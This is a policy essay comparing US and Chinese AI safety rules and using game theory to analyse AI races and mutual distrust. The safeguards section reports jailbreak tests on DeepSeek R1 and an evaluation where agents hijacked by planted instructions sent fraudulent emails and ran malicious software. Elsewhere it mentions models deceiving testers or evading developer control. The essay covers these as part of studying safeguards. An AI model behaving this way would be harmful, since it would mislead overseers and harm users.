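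In the United States, the binding rules on AI developers come from the states. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and it requires the most of those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which include help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks and a model evading its developer's control. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

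These laws require a company to state its safety policy and follow it, but largely let the company decide what the policy says. They may not last. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* notes that in June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a federal AI law. The law firm Pillsbury says the draft would temporarily override certain state AI laws. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes it as adding transparency duties, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed that Congress copy the California and New York laws and a similar Illinois measure, and then stop states from adding their own.

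### China's registration and testing

Under rules in force since August 2023, a Chinese company must assess a chatbot's safety and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, before offering the chatbot to the public. The company writes a bank of test questions and checks the model's answers, and local officials then test the model with their own questions. Services that pass go on a public list, which had 346 entries by the end of March 2025. The regulator also publishes the rules, but not the test results.

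*U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) calls these checks "licensing assessments". The term fits better here than in the United States because a company that skips the checks here breaks a published rule.

The technical standard behind the tests, issued in February 2024, lists 31 risks, most of which concern content, such as challenges to "core socialist values", discrimination, or breaches of privacy. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it ought to refuse. Under the standard, developers should also pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to the use of AI to write malicious software or make biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these. A Chinese model could therefore meet the requirements without being tested on whether it helps people make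 biological weapons.

The 2023 rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt research and internal use, so a company can build a model of any strength and run it in its own laboratory without registering it. This leaves a gap, because a dangerous system could escape the company's control before it is offered to customers. The American order has much the same gap, since a developer can wait until shortly before release to involve the government.

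Several other Chinese rules deal with narrower problems. Since September 2025, companies have had to mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video with both a visible label and hidden data in the file that platforms can detect. This rule binds both developers and platforms and is meant to prevent deception. In December 2025, the regulator published draft rules for companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. The draft required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a human to take over when a user talked of suicide. By July 2026, Sheehan counted "strict rules" for such services among China's completed work, but described its safeguards for AI agents as still emerging. California has also had a law on companion chatbots since January 2026.

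China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time, in an article that commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical standards, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives regulators a firmer legal basis for future rules but does not itself require developers to test anything. Rules on reporting cybersecurity breaches, which took effect two months earlier, matter more in practice for incidents. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious breach within an hour, and most other network operators within four hours. A Chinese bank would have to report promptly if AI agents broke into its servers, but a developer that saw its model try to deceive testers, without breaching any network, would apparently have no such duty.

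In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, also signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models with simulated attacks and be more open about what the models can do. The companies check their own compliance. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety evaluation results with any release in the past year.

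In May 2024, the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The signatories promised to define the levels of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. The commitments are a rare case of leading American and Chinese developers agreeing to the same text, but no government enforces them.

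### How parallel are the two tracks?

| Area | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Voluntary classified test, run by the government; export controls used once to force a withdrawal | Mandatory test before public release, mostly of content; developers told to watch for malicious software |
| Biological misuse | No federal requirement in the June order; California makes large developers publish how they assess the risk | Named in the testing standard, with no public pass mark |
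| Loss of control | Voluntary company controls and audits; covered by the plans California requires | Named in the testing standard; safeguards for agents still emerging |
| Incident reporting | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger; no general federal duty for AI incidents | One to four hours for serious cybersecurity breaches; no clear duty for other AI incidents |
| Open-weight release (publishing a model for anyone to download and run) | The federal framework leaves released models alone | A public chatbot must register; the rules do not directly restrict publishing the model |

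Both governments act on cyber misuse and examine models before their public release. American officials want to know how well a model can attack a network, while Chinese officials mainly want to know how it answers questions. China's focus may be moving closer to America's. Concordia AI's annual report, as Thorbecke summarizes it, finds that as AI agents have spread, China's concern has shifted from what systems can say to what they can do.

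Biological misuse and loss of control are less well covered. Both countries name these dangers in official documents, and the big American companies run their own tests for them. But neither government has publicly required a model to pass a test for either danger before release. The strongest binding duty in either country probably comes from a single US state, California.

Only China requires labels and registration nationwide. These measures protect the public from fraud and help the state control information, but they would do little to stop an engineered pathogen or a runaway agent. A count of rules therefore makes China look further ahead on catastrophic risks than it is.

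Werbach saw both governments converging on support for open-weight models in 2025, and neither has since required developers to withhold a dangerous one. This is a serious gap because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Washington has considered restricting the use of Chinese models inside the United States, but that would not stop criminals abroad from using them.

### Did either country act because of the other?

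Neither government adopted these measures in return for a promise from the other. China's registration system serves domestic censorship, and Beijing would be unlikely to drop it if Washington abandoned testing. The American review followed from Anthropic's announcement about Mythos. Sheehan observes that Chinese policy experts readily adapt American ideas, so some of the resemblance between the two systems comes from copying. But this is still parallel action, because a government can keep an idea it borrowed even if the other government drops it.

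Competition with China did influence how strict the American order is. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the White House canceled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, after calls from technology leaders and from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. The most prominent public objection was that the draft would slow American developers in the race with China. Twelve days later Trump signed a version that cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30. A second objection, that voluntary review could turn into licensing, may have contributed as much to the cut.

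Still, the episode suggests that domestic benefit alone doesn't explain what each side requires. Washington would probably keep a cyber review even if China had none, because Mythos-class models threaten American banks too. But it might have kept the longer review if it had worried less about falling behind. Sheehan argues that Beijing built the world's most detailed AI regulations without dramatically slowing innovation, which makes that worry harder to justify.

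### How well do the safeguards work?

Rules matter only if they make models harder to misuse, and the public evidence on whether they do is limited and old. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco, an American technology company, and the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek's R1 with 50 harmful requests drawn at random from HarmBench, a public collection. They used an automated jailbreak, which rewords requests to get past a model's refusals. The jailbreak worked on 100 percent of the requests to R1, 26 percent of those to OpenAI's o1-preview, and 96 percent of those to Llama 3.1, a large open-weight model from the American company Meta. Llama's result suggests that the developer's choices mattered more than the country.

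The American government's testing center, since renamed, published a broader comparison on 30 September 2025. When its testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The testers also tried to hijack AI agents in a simulated environment by planting malicious instructions in material the agents had to read. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the American models, and some sent fraudulent emails or ran malicious software.

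The American agency had an obvious interest in American models outperforming a rival's, and it also scored the models on how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. But the gap is so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it, and the Cisco test supports the finding for DeepSeek. DeepSeek had signed the industry commitments in December 2024, weeks before it released R1.

Its models could do badly in both tests and still satisfy Chinese regulators. The official standard concentrates on political and social content, and a registered chatbot can use filters to screen users' questions and its own answers. Those filters do not come with the downloaded model, so even a strict Chinese review of the public service would do little to protect Americans from the downloadable version.

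Companies in both countries have replaced these models several times since, and the gap may have narrowed or widened. CAISSI would be well placed to repeat the comparison, but while it keeps its results private, neither the public nor Beijing can learn from them.

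## When is it enough for each government to act in its own interest?

Parallel action, which is how the United States and China make their AI rules today, is enough when a country gains more protection from a measure than it gives up by adopting it. Parallel action is not enough when too much of the benefit goes to other countries, or when a country that holds back would lose badly if its rival did not.

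A few small examples show when self-interest is enough and when trust matters. The numbers are only illustrations. They measure everything a government cares about, such as money, lives and security, on a single scale. A possible harm counts in proportion to its probability, so a 2 percent chance of losing 700 counts as a loss of 14.

### Measures that pay for themselves

Suppose a safety measure costs a country 10 and reduces its own expected harm by 14. The country gains 4 by adopting the measure. If that gain doesn't depend on what its rival does, the government should adopt the measure either way. When this is true for both governments, both will act in their own interest without needing an agreement.

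Talking may still be useful, because governments act on what they believe. Beijing will not adopt the measure if it thinks the measure would prevent only 8 in harm and impose a burden of 10. American evidence that it would prevent 14 could change Beijing's mind, and Chinese experts could check that evidence themselves. Sheehan recommends exchanges of this kind on how to test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Knowing how to test for an ability can come close to knowing how to build it, so Sheehan would compare how much a technique improves safety with how much it improves capability. If it makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want even an adversary to use it.

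### The prisoner's dilemma

Now suppose a measure costs the country that takes it 10 and spares each of two countries 7, because the harm it prevents would cross borders. If only one country acts, it has a net loss of 3 and the other gains 7. If both act, each spends 10 and is spared 14, for a net gain of 4. If neither acts, each gets 0.

If its rival acts, a government gets 4 by acting too and 7 by doing nothing. If the rival does nothing, the government gets −3 by acting and 0 by doing nothing. Doing nothing is better by 3 either way, so neither acts, and both end up with 0 when they could have had 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each gain by betraying the other, although both would be better off if both kept silent. Trust alone doesn't solve the problem, because even a government that was certain its rival would act would do better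 by doing nothing.

Repetition can solve this problem. Suppose the two governments face the same choice every year, and each acts until one of them fails to, after which both stop for good. Let *w* be the weight on the future, meaning how much a payoff next year is worth compared with the same payoff now. Keeping the arrangement is worth 4 + 4*w* + 4*w*² and so on, or 4/(1 − *w*) in total. Cheating brings 7 in the first year and 0 afterwards. Keeping the arrangement is therefore at least as good if 4/(1 − *w*) ≥ 7, so *w* must be at least (7 − 4)/(7 − 0), or about 0.43. This condition is not demanding, since even a government that cared only half as much about next year as about this one would comply.

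AI makes the condition harder to meet, because the weight a government puts on the future depends both on its patience and on the chance that its rival will still be able to respond next year. Suppose a patient government values next year's payoff at 90 percent of this year's, but believes there is a 60 percent chance that one country will gain a decisive lead within the year, after which the loser could no longer retaliate. Its weight on the future is then 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so it does better by cheating. The expected lead may also make cheating more tempting, because the cheater is more likely to gain it. If cheating were worth 12 instead of 7, the necessary weight would rise to (12 − 4)/12, or about 0.67.

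Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this problem for two countries in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. It may arrive in any round, and its arrival ends the game. If it is unlikely to arrive in any given round, the countries can sustain restraint as long as steady, careful development leaves them better off than mutual racing. If the repeated game were an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and both countries knew which round would be the last, restraint would fail from the start. Neither side would have a reason to hold back in the last round, so neither could threaten to punish cheating in the round before it, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round.

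### Restraint that pays only if the other side matches it

In the last example, each government decides whether to hold back a powerful model that it might lose control of. If both hold back, each gets 4, and if both race, each gets 0. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets −6. The racer gets only 2 because its lead comes with a chance of a catastrophe that would hurt it too.

A government that is sure its rival will hold back now prefers to hold back as well, since 4 is better than 2. If it is sure the rival will race, it prefers to race, since 0 is better than −6. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone. This is called an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each chase a hare if they expect the others to leave.

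A government is usually unsure whether its rival will hold back. Let *q* be the chance that it does. On average, restraint is worth 4*q* − 6(1 − *q*), or 10*q* − 6, and racing is worth 2*q*. Restraint is better only if 10*q* − 6 > 2*q*, which gives *q* > 0.75. Both governments may therefore prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome and still race, because each thinks there is only a 70 percent chance that the other will hold back.

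Trusting a rival to reciprocate restraint is not enough, because the rival must also expect restraint from the other side. Suppose Washington is 90 percent sure that Beijing would reciprocate, but only 80 percent sure that Beijing believes the United States will hold back. If Beijing races whenever it does not believe this, the chance that it holds back is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent, which is slightly too low for restraint to be in Washington's interest.

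The threshold depends on the payoffs, so it varies between arrangements. Here, a government loses 6 by holding back alone instead of racing and gains 2 if both hold back, so the threshold is 6/(6 + 2), or 75 percent. If it lost only 2 by holding back alone, the threshold would fall to 2/(2 + 2), or 50 percent. Shorter pauses or quick detection of cheating could lower the threshold by reducing that loss.

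| Outcome for one country | Measure that pays for itself | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both act or hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It does so alone | 4 | −3 | −6 |
| Only its rival does so | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Neither does | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What it needs before acting | Nothing from its rival | A long enough future in which cheating has consequences | More than a 75 percent chance that its rival holds back |

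In all three columns, each country gets 4 if both act and 0 if neither does. The columns differ only in the outcomes when one country acts alone, so two governments can agree on how good mutual restraint would be and still disagree about whether it is possible.

### Where real measures belong

Securing a model's weights, the numbers set during training, is mostly in a country's own interest. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a company that lets foreign spies or criminals steal them loses control of its product and strengthens its enemies. Washington would want American weights protected even if Chinese companies were careless with theirs. This reasoning doesn't apply to the models that Chinese developers give away. Publishing them wins users, while the harm from misuse can fall on any country. If Beijing restricted these releases, Chinese companies would lose users and foreigners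 would get much of the benefit, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

Testing for biological misuse seems to be another measure that serves a government's own interest, because an engineered pathogen could kill people in the country that developed the model. Sheehan's proposal for safety in parallel relies on this kind of self-interest. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game theory scenarios for testing AI models, instead classifies the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, where each side wants to adopt them only if the other does. Neither government has publicly required a biological test, which is odd if the benefit at home is so clear. They may be underestimating the danger. It is also possible that the test is cheap but failing it is expensive, because the developer then has to delay or weaken its product while competitors can still sell theirs.

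A government can benefit from a mild version of a measure whatever its rivals do, but from a stricter version only if they adopt it too. Perhaps the 30 days of early access in the American order were worthwhile whatever China did, while the 60 days that the White House cut from the draft would have been worthwhile only if Chinese developers waited too.

Whether a government has a selfish reason to send a warning depends on what the warning is about. If American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese bank, Washington would want to tell Beijing so that Beijing did not mistake the accident for an attack. A warning about a new way around models' safeguards mostly helps the country that receives it, and it may reveal the sender's own weaknesses. That situation is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, but the two governments could probably still cooperate, because each warning gives away little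 and a government that gets none in return can stop sending them.

People disagree most about delaying a stronger model. It looks like a prisoner's dilemma to someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely and expects the winner to dominate, but like an assurance game to someone who thinks a race could easily ruin both countries. A government that expected to lose control of its own new model would hold it back even if its rival raced ahead.

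The heads of two leading AI companies have described their position in terms that fit an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These statements commit neither man to anything, and they concern competition between companies, so they are weak evidence of what either government would do.

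### How competition erodes safety

Researchers have tried to make these intuitions precise with formal models of AI races. In the best-known early model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which is the worst outcome for everyone. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster).

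In this model, each team gives up a little safety for a better chance of winning, the others do the same, and this continues until no team gains by reducing safety further. Disaster is more likely when there is more enmity between teams and, in most situations, when there are more teams. It is less likely when ability matters more to who wins, because reducing safety then improves a team's chances less.

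Surprisingly, teams can be safer when they know less about their abilities. For two teams with enmity at 1 and a maximum ability of 2, the formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows anyone's ability, including its own. The chance is 33 percent if each team knows only its own ability, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to keep up. It is 42 percent if both teams know both abilities, because teams that discover they are nearly level compete hardest. But keeping abilities secret from the other team isn't always safer. With enmity at 0.5 and a maximum ability of 0.5, the chance is 50 percent if the teams know nothing, 78 percent if each knows only its own ability, and 67 percent if both know both.

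The information result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model and applies it to two states. It finds that public information about abilities is less dangerous than private information, except when even a small lead almost guarantees victory. States that learn each other's abilities may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. The first effect is stronger when luck matters enough.

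These results concern information about how far ahead a rival is. The dialogue between Washington and Beijing could instead cover how careful each side is. Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about the other country's safeguards will assume it has abandoned safety to win. Both models are consistent with this. But officials may find the two kinds of information hard to separate, since a detailed report on an AI system's dangerous ability also shows what the system can do.

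### Which game are the two countries playing?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than the worst possible defeat. Most newer models allow it to be worse, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

In a simple model by Abraham and colleagues, each country develops AGI at either a normal or an accelerated pace. Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first but harms both countries, for example by creating a risk of uncontrolled AI. Suppose that being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent. The higher chance is worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 to that country. If the harm to each country is below 2.4, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is higher, they are in an assurance game.

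Crossing that line does not make restraint easy. Under these payoffs, the confidence each country needs in the other's restraint equals the gain from accelerating divided by the shared cost, so governments need less trust in each other when both have a greater fear of catastrophe. With a shared cost of 3, the required confidence is 2.4/3, or 80 percent. It falls to 40 percent only when the cost reaches 6.

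A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes the same argument using the probability of catastrophe. If the rival has stopped, a government that builds superintelligence alone gets either victory or catastrophe, while one that also stops gets neither. If catastrophe is 9 times as bad as victory is good, a 10 percent chance of it is enough to make stopping the better choice. If it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough.

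As the post points out, this crossover does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race, but the amount of trust required does. If victory is worth 1, catastrophe −9 and losing to the rival −1, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, each side needs to be about 44 percent confident that the other will stop. If losing is worth −5 instead, each side needs to be about 71 percent confident. A government that sees defeat as close to slavery could therefore agree that mutual restraint is best and still find restraint too risky.

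Other writers reach opposite conclusions because they start with different payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes an arms race in which each country's payoff is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone always loses by this measure, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. But the formula leaves out catastrophe, because the paper treats strategic defeat as an immediate danger and loss of control as a future one. The paper therefore assumes most of its conclusion. Katzke and Futerman (2024) instead assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", because the same assumptions that make racing attractive also make war and loss of control more likely.

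*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for all of these possibilities in one model. Two states either pause or race towards superintelligence, and a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the two are level, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly sure that someone can build superintelligence, the result depends on how bad the catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. Both states race if the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, they are in an assurance game. More doubt about who would win lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2.

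Roussel and colleagues also describe a situation that the symmetrical examples miss, in which one country is well ahead. Suppose it would win 88 percent of the time if both played the same way, and that a catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway, while the country behind races whatever the leader does, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. More trust would not help, as the leader would be right to expect its rival to race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is more optimistic about some cases of this kind, and describes a model in which the country behind leaves a risky technology alone until it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or that the country behind is not very capable. *The IAEA Solution* suggests a bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries and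 the country behind gives up the dangerous technology.

### Races in which rivals can respond

In most of these models, each side chooses only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. A disaster becomes possible whenever the best model gets ahead of that research. If the risk is low, both firms race. If the risk is moderate, it is stable for both to race or for both to keep pace with safety research. If the risk is high, constant racing is no longer stable, because the leading firm gains by slowing down even if its rival does not. Restraint is easier to sustain when the firms are more patient or safety research advances faster.

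In this model, information about a rival's progress is helpful. If firms can hide new models inside the company, one of them can build a lasting lead before the other notices, so restraint is harder to maintain. In the older model by Armstrong and colleagues, such information can do harm because teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to what a rival does later. Knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. When rivals can react, the same knowledge lets them respond quickly to cheating, which gives each a reason not to cheat.

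In Fudenberg and Koh's other model, from *Racing to Ruin*, the firms distrust each other. A firm that stops cannot start again, and each suspects that its rival may be of a type that never stops. In one numerical example from the paper, both firms race until disaster if each believes there is less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. Above about 17 percent, two firms that are both willing to stop will rarely race forever. Between those figures, either outcome is possible. The thresholds are far below 75 percent because racing in this example leads to disaster quickly and almost surely, so a firm risks comparatively little by stopping first. Faster detection has a drawback in this model because it gives each firm a reason to wait until it sees the other stop.

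According to the paper, the model may also apply to states such as the United States and China. But a government can restart a halted project much more easily than this model allows, so a stop would reassure its rival less.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

All of these models treat each player as a single mind, but real governments contain people who want different things, and they depend on companies with other interests. Roussel and colleagues call these situations "nested games" and give the example of an American party that makes short-term choices to win the next election and hurts the country later. A company may receive most of the profit from a new AI model while the public bears most of the risk. Its lobbyists could then push a government to race even if the country as a whole would gain from restraint. A rival therefore has to estimate both whether the president means a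 promise and whether it would survive that pressure.

The models also usually assume that both sides know the payoffs and agree on them. Nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, and the 15 percent in Roussel and colleagues' model rests on surveys of researchers who disagree widely. If Washington sees an assurance game and Beijing sees a prisoner's dilemma, Beijing will race even if it fully trusts Washington. Washington then needs to know how much Beijing fears a catastrophe, which is a different question from whether Beijing keeps its promises. Root (2026) concludes in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

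Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, as well as opinion polls and the Bletchley Declaration. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain, and it is little help in judging how Chinese leaders weigh the danger against the prize. Public worry also doesn't always produce lasting policy. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which they also cite, in January 2025.

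Models with only two players may understate the danger of a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" where rivals deploy AI early even though they expect to lose by it. It models two identical players but acknowledges that companies and smaller states may also be in the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent when enmity and maximum ability are both set to 1 and the teams have no information. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

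Other developers can also undermine an agreement between two governments that would otherwise work. In the assurance game, a company in a third country might overtake both governments while they hold back. If that possibility lowers the value of mutual restraint from 4 to 3, each government must be at least 86 percent confident that the other will hold back, up from 75 percent. If it lowers the value to 2, holding back is no better than racing against a restrained rival, so no amount of trust between Washington and Beijing would be enough.

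## Why do the two governments distrust each other over AI?

In the assurance game, restraint makes sense for a government only if it is fairly sure its rival will hold back too. Washington and Beijing both have reasons to doubt that the other will. American officials accuse China of breaking into US infrastructure, copying American AI models and obtaining banned chips. Chinese officials see a long US effort to keep their country behind, with safety as the latest excuse. Some of these grievances rest on good evidence, while others come from steps that one side took mainly to protect itself.

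### The security dilemma

A government that makes itself safer can make its rival less safe, even if it has no plan to attack. The rival cannot be sure that there is no such plan, so it takes precautions, which the first government sees as proof that it was right to worry. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the "security dilemma" in 1950. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, applies it to AI and argues that abandoning all cooperation would leave neither country safer.

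Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defense and when a rival cannot tell whether a state is preparing to attack or to defend itself. AI that finds flaws in software makes the two kinds of preparation hard to tell apart, because the same search shows its owner what to repair and what to break into.

Beijing's reaction to Claude Mythos is a good example of this distrust. Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations through Project Glasswing so they could fix flaws in their systems before criminals found them. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that officials in Beijing saw the model as a possible offensive weapon and asked why Anthropic would not let China use it for normal purposes. The officials planned no immediate action against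 American AI companies but were preparing responses in case Washington punished Chinese ones.

Tightening chip rules is weak evidence of hostility, but weak evidence can add up. Suppose Beijing sees a 50 percent chance that Washington wants only to protect itself and a 50 percent chance that it is hostile and wants to keep China permanently behind. Suppose also that a protective government would tighten its chip rules 60 percent of the time, and a hostile one 90 percent. A new rule then raises the probability of hostility from 50 percent to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent. Each step multiplies the odds by 1.5, so after five steps Beijing would be about 88 percent sure that Washington was hostile, even if it never was. That figure is too high if all five steps came from a single decision in Washington, but officials who already expect the worst may not correct for this.

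### Washington's grounds

The strongest American evidence concerns hacking. In February 2024, US security agencies reported that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the computer networks of American energy, water and transport operators, in some cases staying there for at least five years. Most of these networks held little worth spying on, so the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt services in a crisis. Beijing denied the hacking, and a Chinese cybersecurity agency claimed that Washington had invented the story. In April 2025, however, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the attacks at a private meeting in Geneva. China makes similar accusations. In October 2025, its security ministry accused the NSA of hacking the center that keeps China's official time.

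The dispute over copying is newer and directly about AI. It concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. This can save a developer much of the cost of building the same abilities from scratch. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They said the companies sent millions of requests and used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around restrictions on Chinese users. Moonshot allegedly used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation, which is a weaker claim than saying it had ordered the copying.

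China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said that American companies distill Chinese models too, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry mostly defended distillation as a common and neutral technique. The American agencies do not dispute that, but they object to how Chinese companies got access to American models. The ministry's statement, as Xinhua reports it, did not address the resellers.

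The American document also contains a mistake, in either its dates or its list of models. It says DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The mistake doesn't disprove the campaign, but it gives Beijing an easy way to question the rest of the document.

American officials also believe Chinese companies are getting chips they are not allowed to buy. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes their suspicion that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. Singapore's government has confirmed that it investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, and the US Justice Department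 later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. That is a different matter, because American controls on the physical export of chips did not cover remote use. A Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia was using a gap in the rules that many members of Congress wanted to close. Such rentals are not much evidence that China would break an agreement it had signed.

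The United States also worries that China's civilian AI research ends up in its armed forces. Beijing's official strategy of "military-civil fusion" encourages companies, universities and the military to share technology. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of companies it says aid the Chinese military. China's foreign ministry objected to Washington's broad idea of national security and its "unreasonable suppression" of Chinese companies, according to Space War's *Beijing says 'firmly opposed' to US blacklist of Chinese companies*. The Pentagon also signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025, so the two systems differ less than the list suggests, although American companies can refuse military work more easily than Chinese ones.

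Finally, China has often failed to answer in a crisis. When American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, as Lim and Kok recall. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. Beijing said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The Belgrade bombing killed three Chinese citizens, and Beijing never accepted that it was an accident.

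On 6 July 2026 China tested a long-range missile from a submarine. The United States complained that China had warned only some of the countries concerned, and had given them two hours' notice at most. China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, called the notice a gesture of goodwill and accused Washington of double standards, according to CGTN's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026). The two governments had no shared rule for whom to warn or how early, so they ended up arguing over the warning itself. An AI incident channel with no definition of an incident could easily lead to the same argument.

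### Beijing's grounds

Chip controls are China's main complaint. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. Weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. He later denied that the controls were a "technology blockade". Both statements can be true if the controls cover only a few products, but the first makes it hard to persuade Beijing that the aim is purely defensive.

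The Trump administration tightened the controls on 16 November 2026, and the new rule took effect three days later, the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. The rule deals with the gap that Megaspeed's customers were using. A data center needs a US license for its advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters also need a license to ship such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

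The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule that the Commerce Department published, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury also leads the American side of the AI safety talks, so a Chinese official sitting opposite Bessent would find it hard to treat the talks as separate from the latest restrictions.

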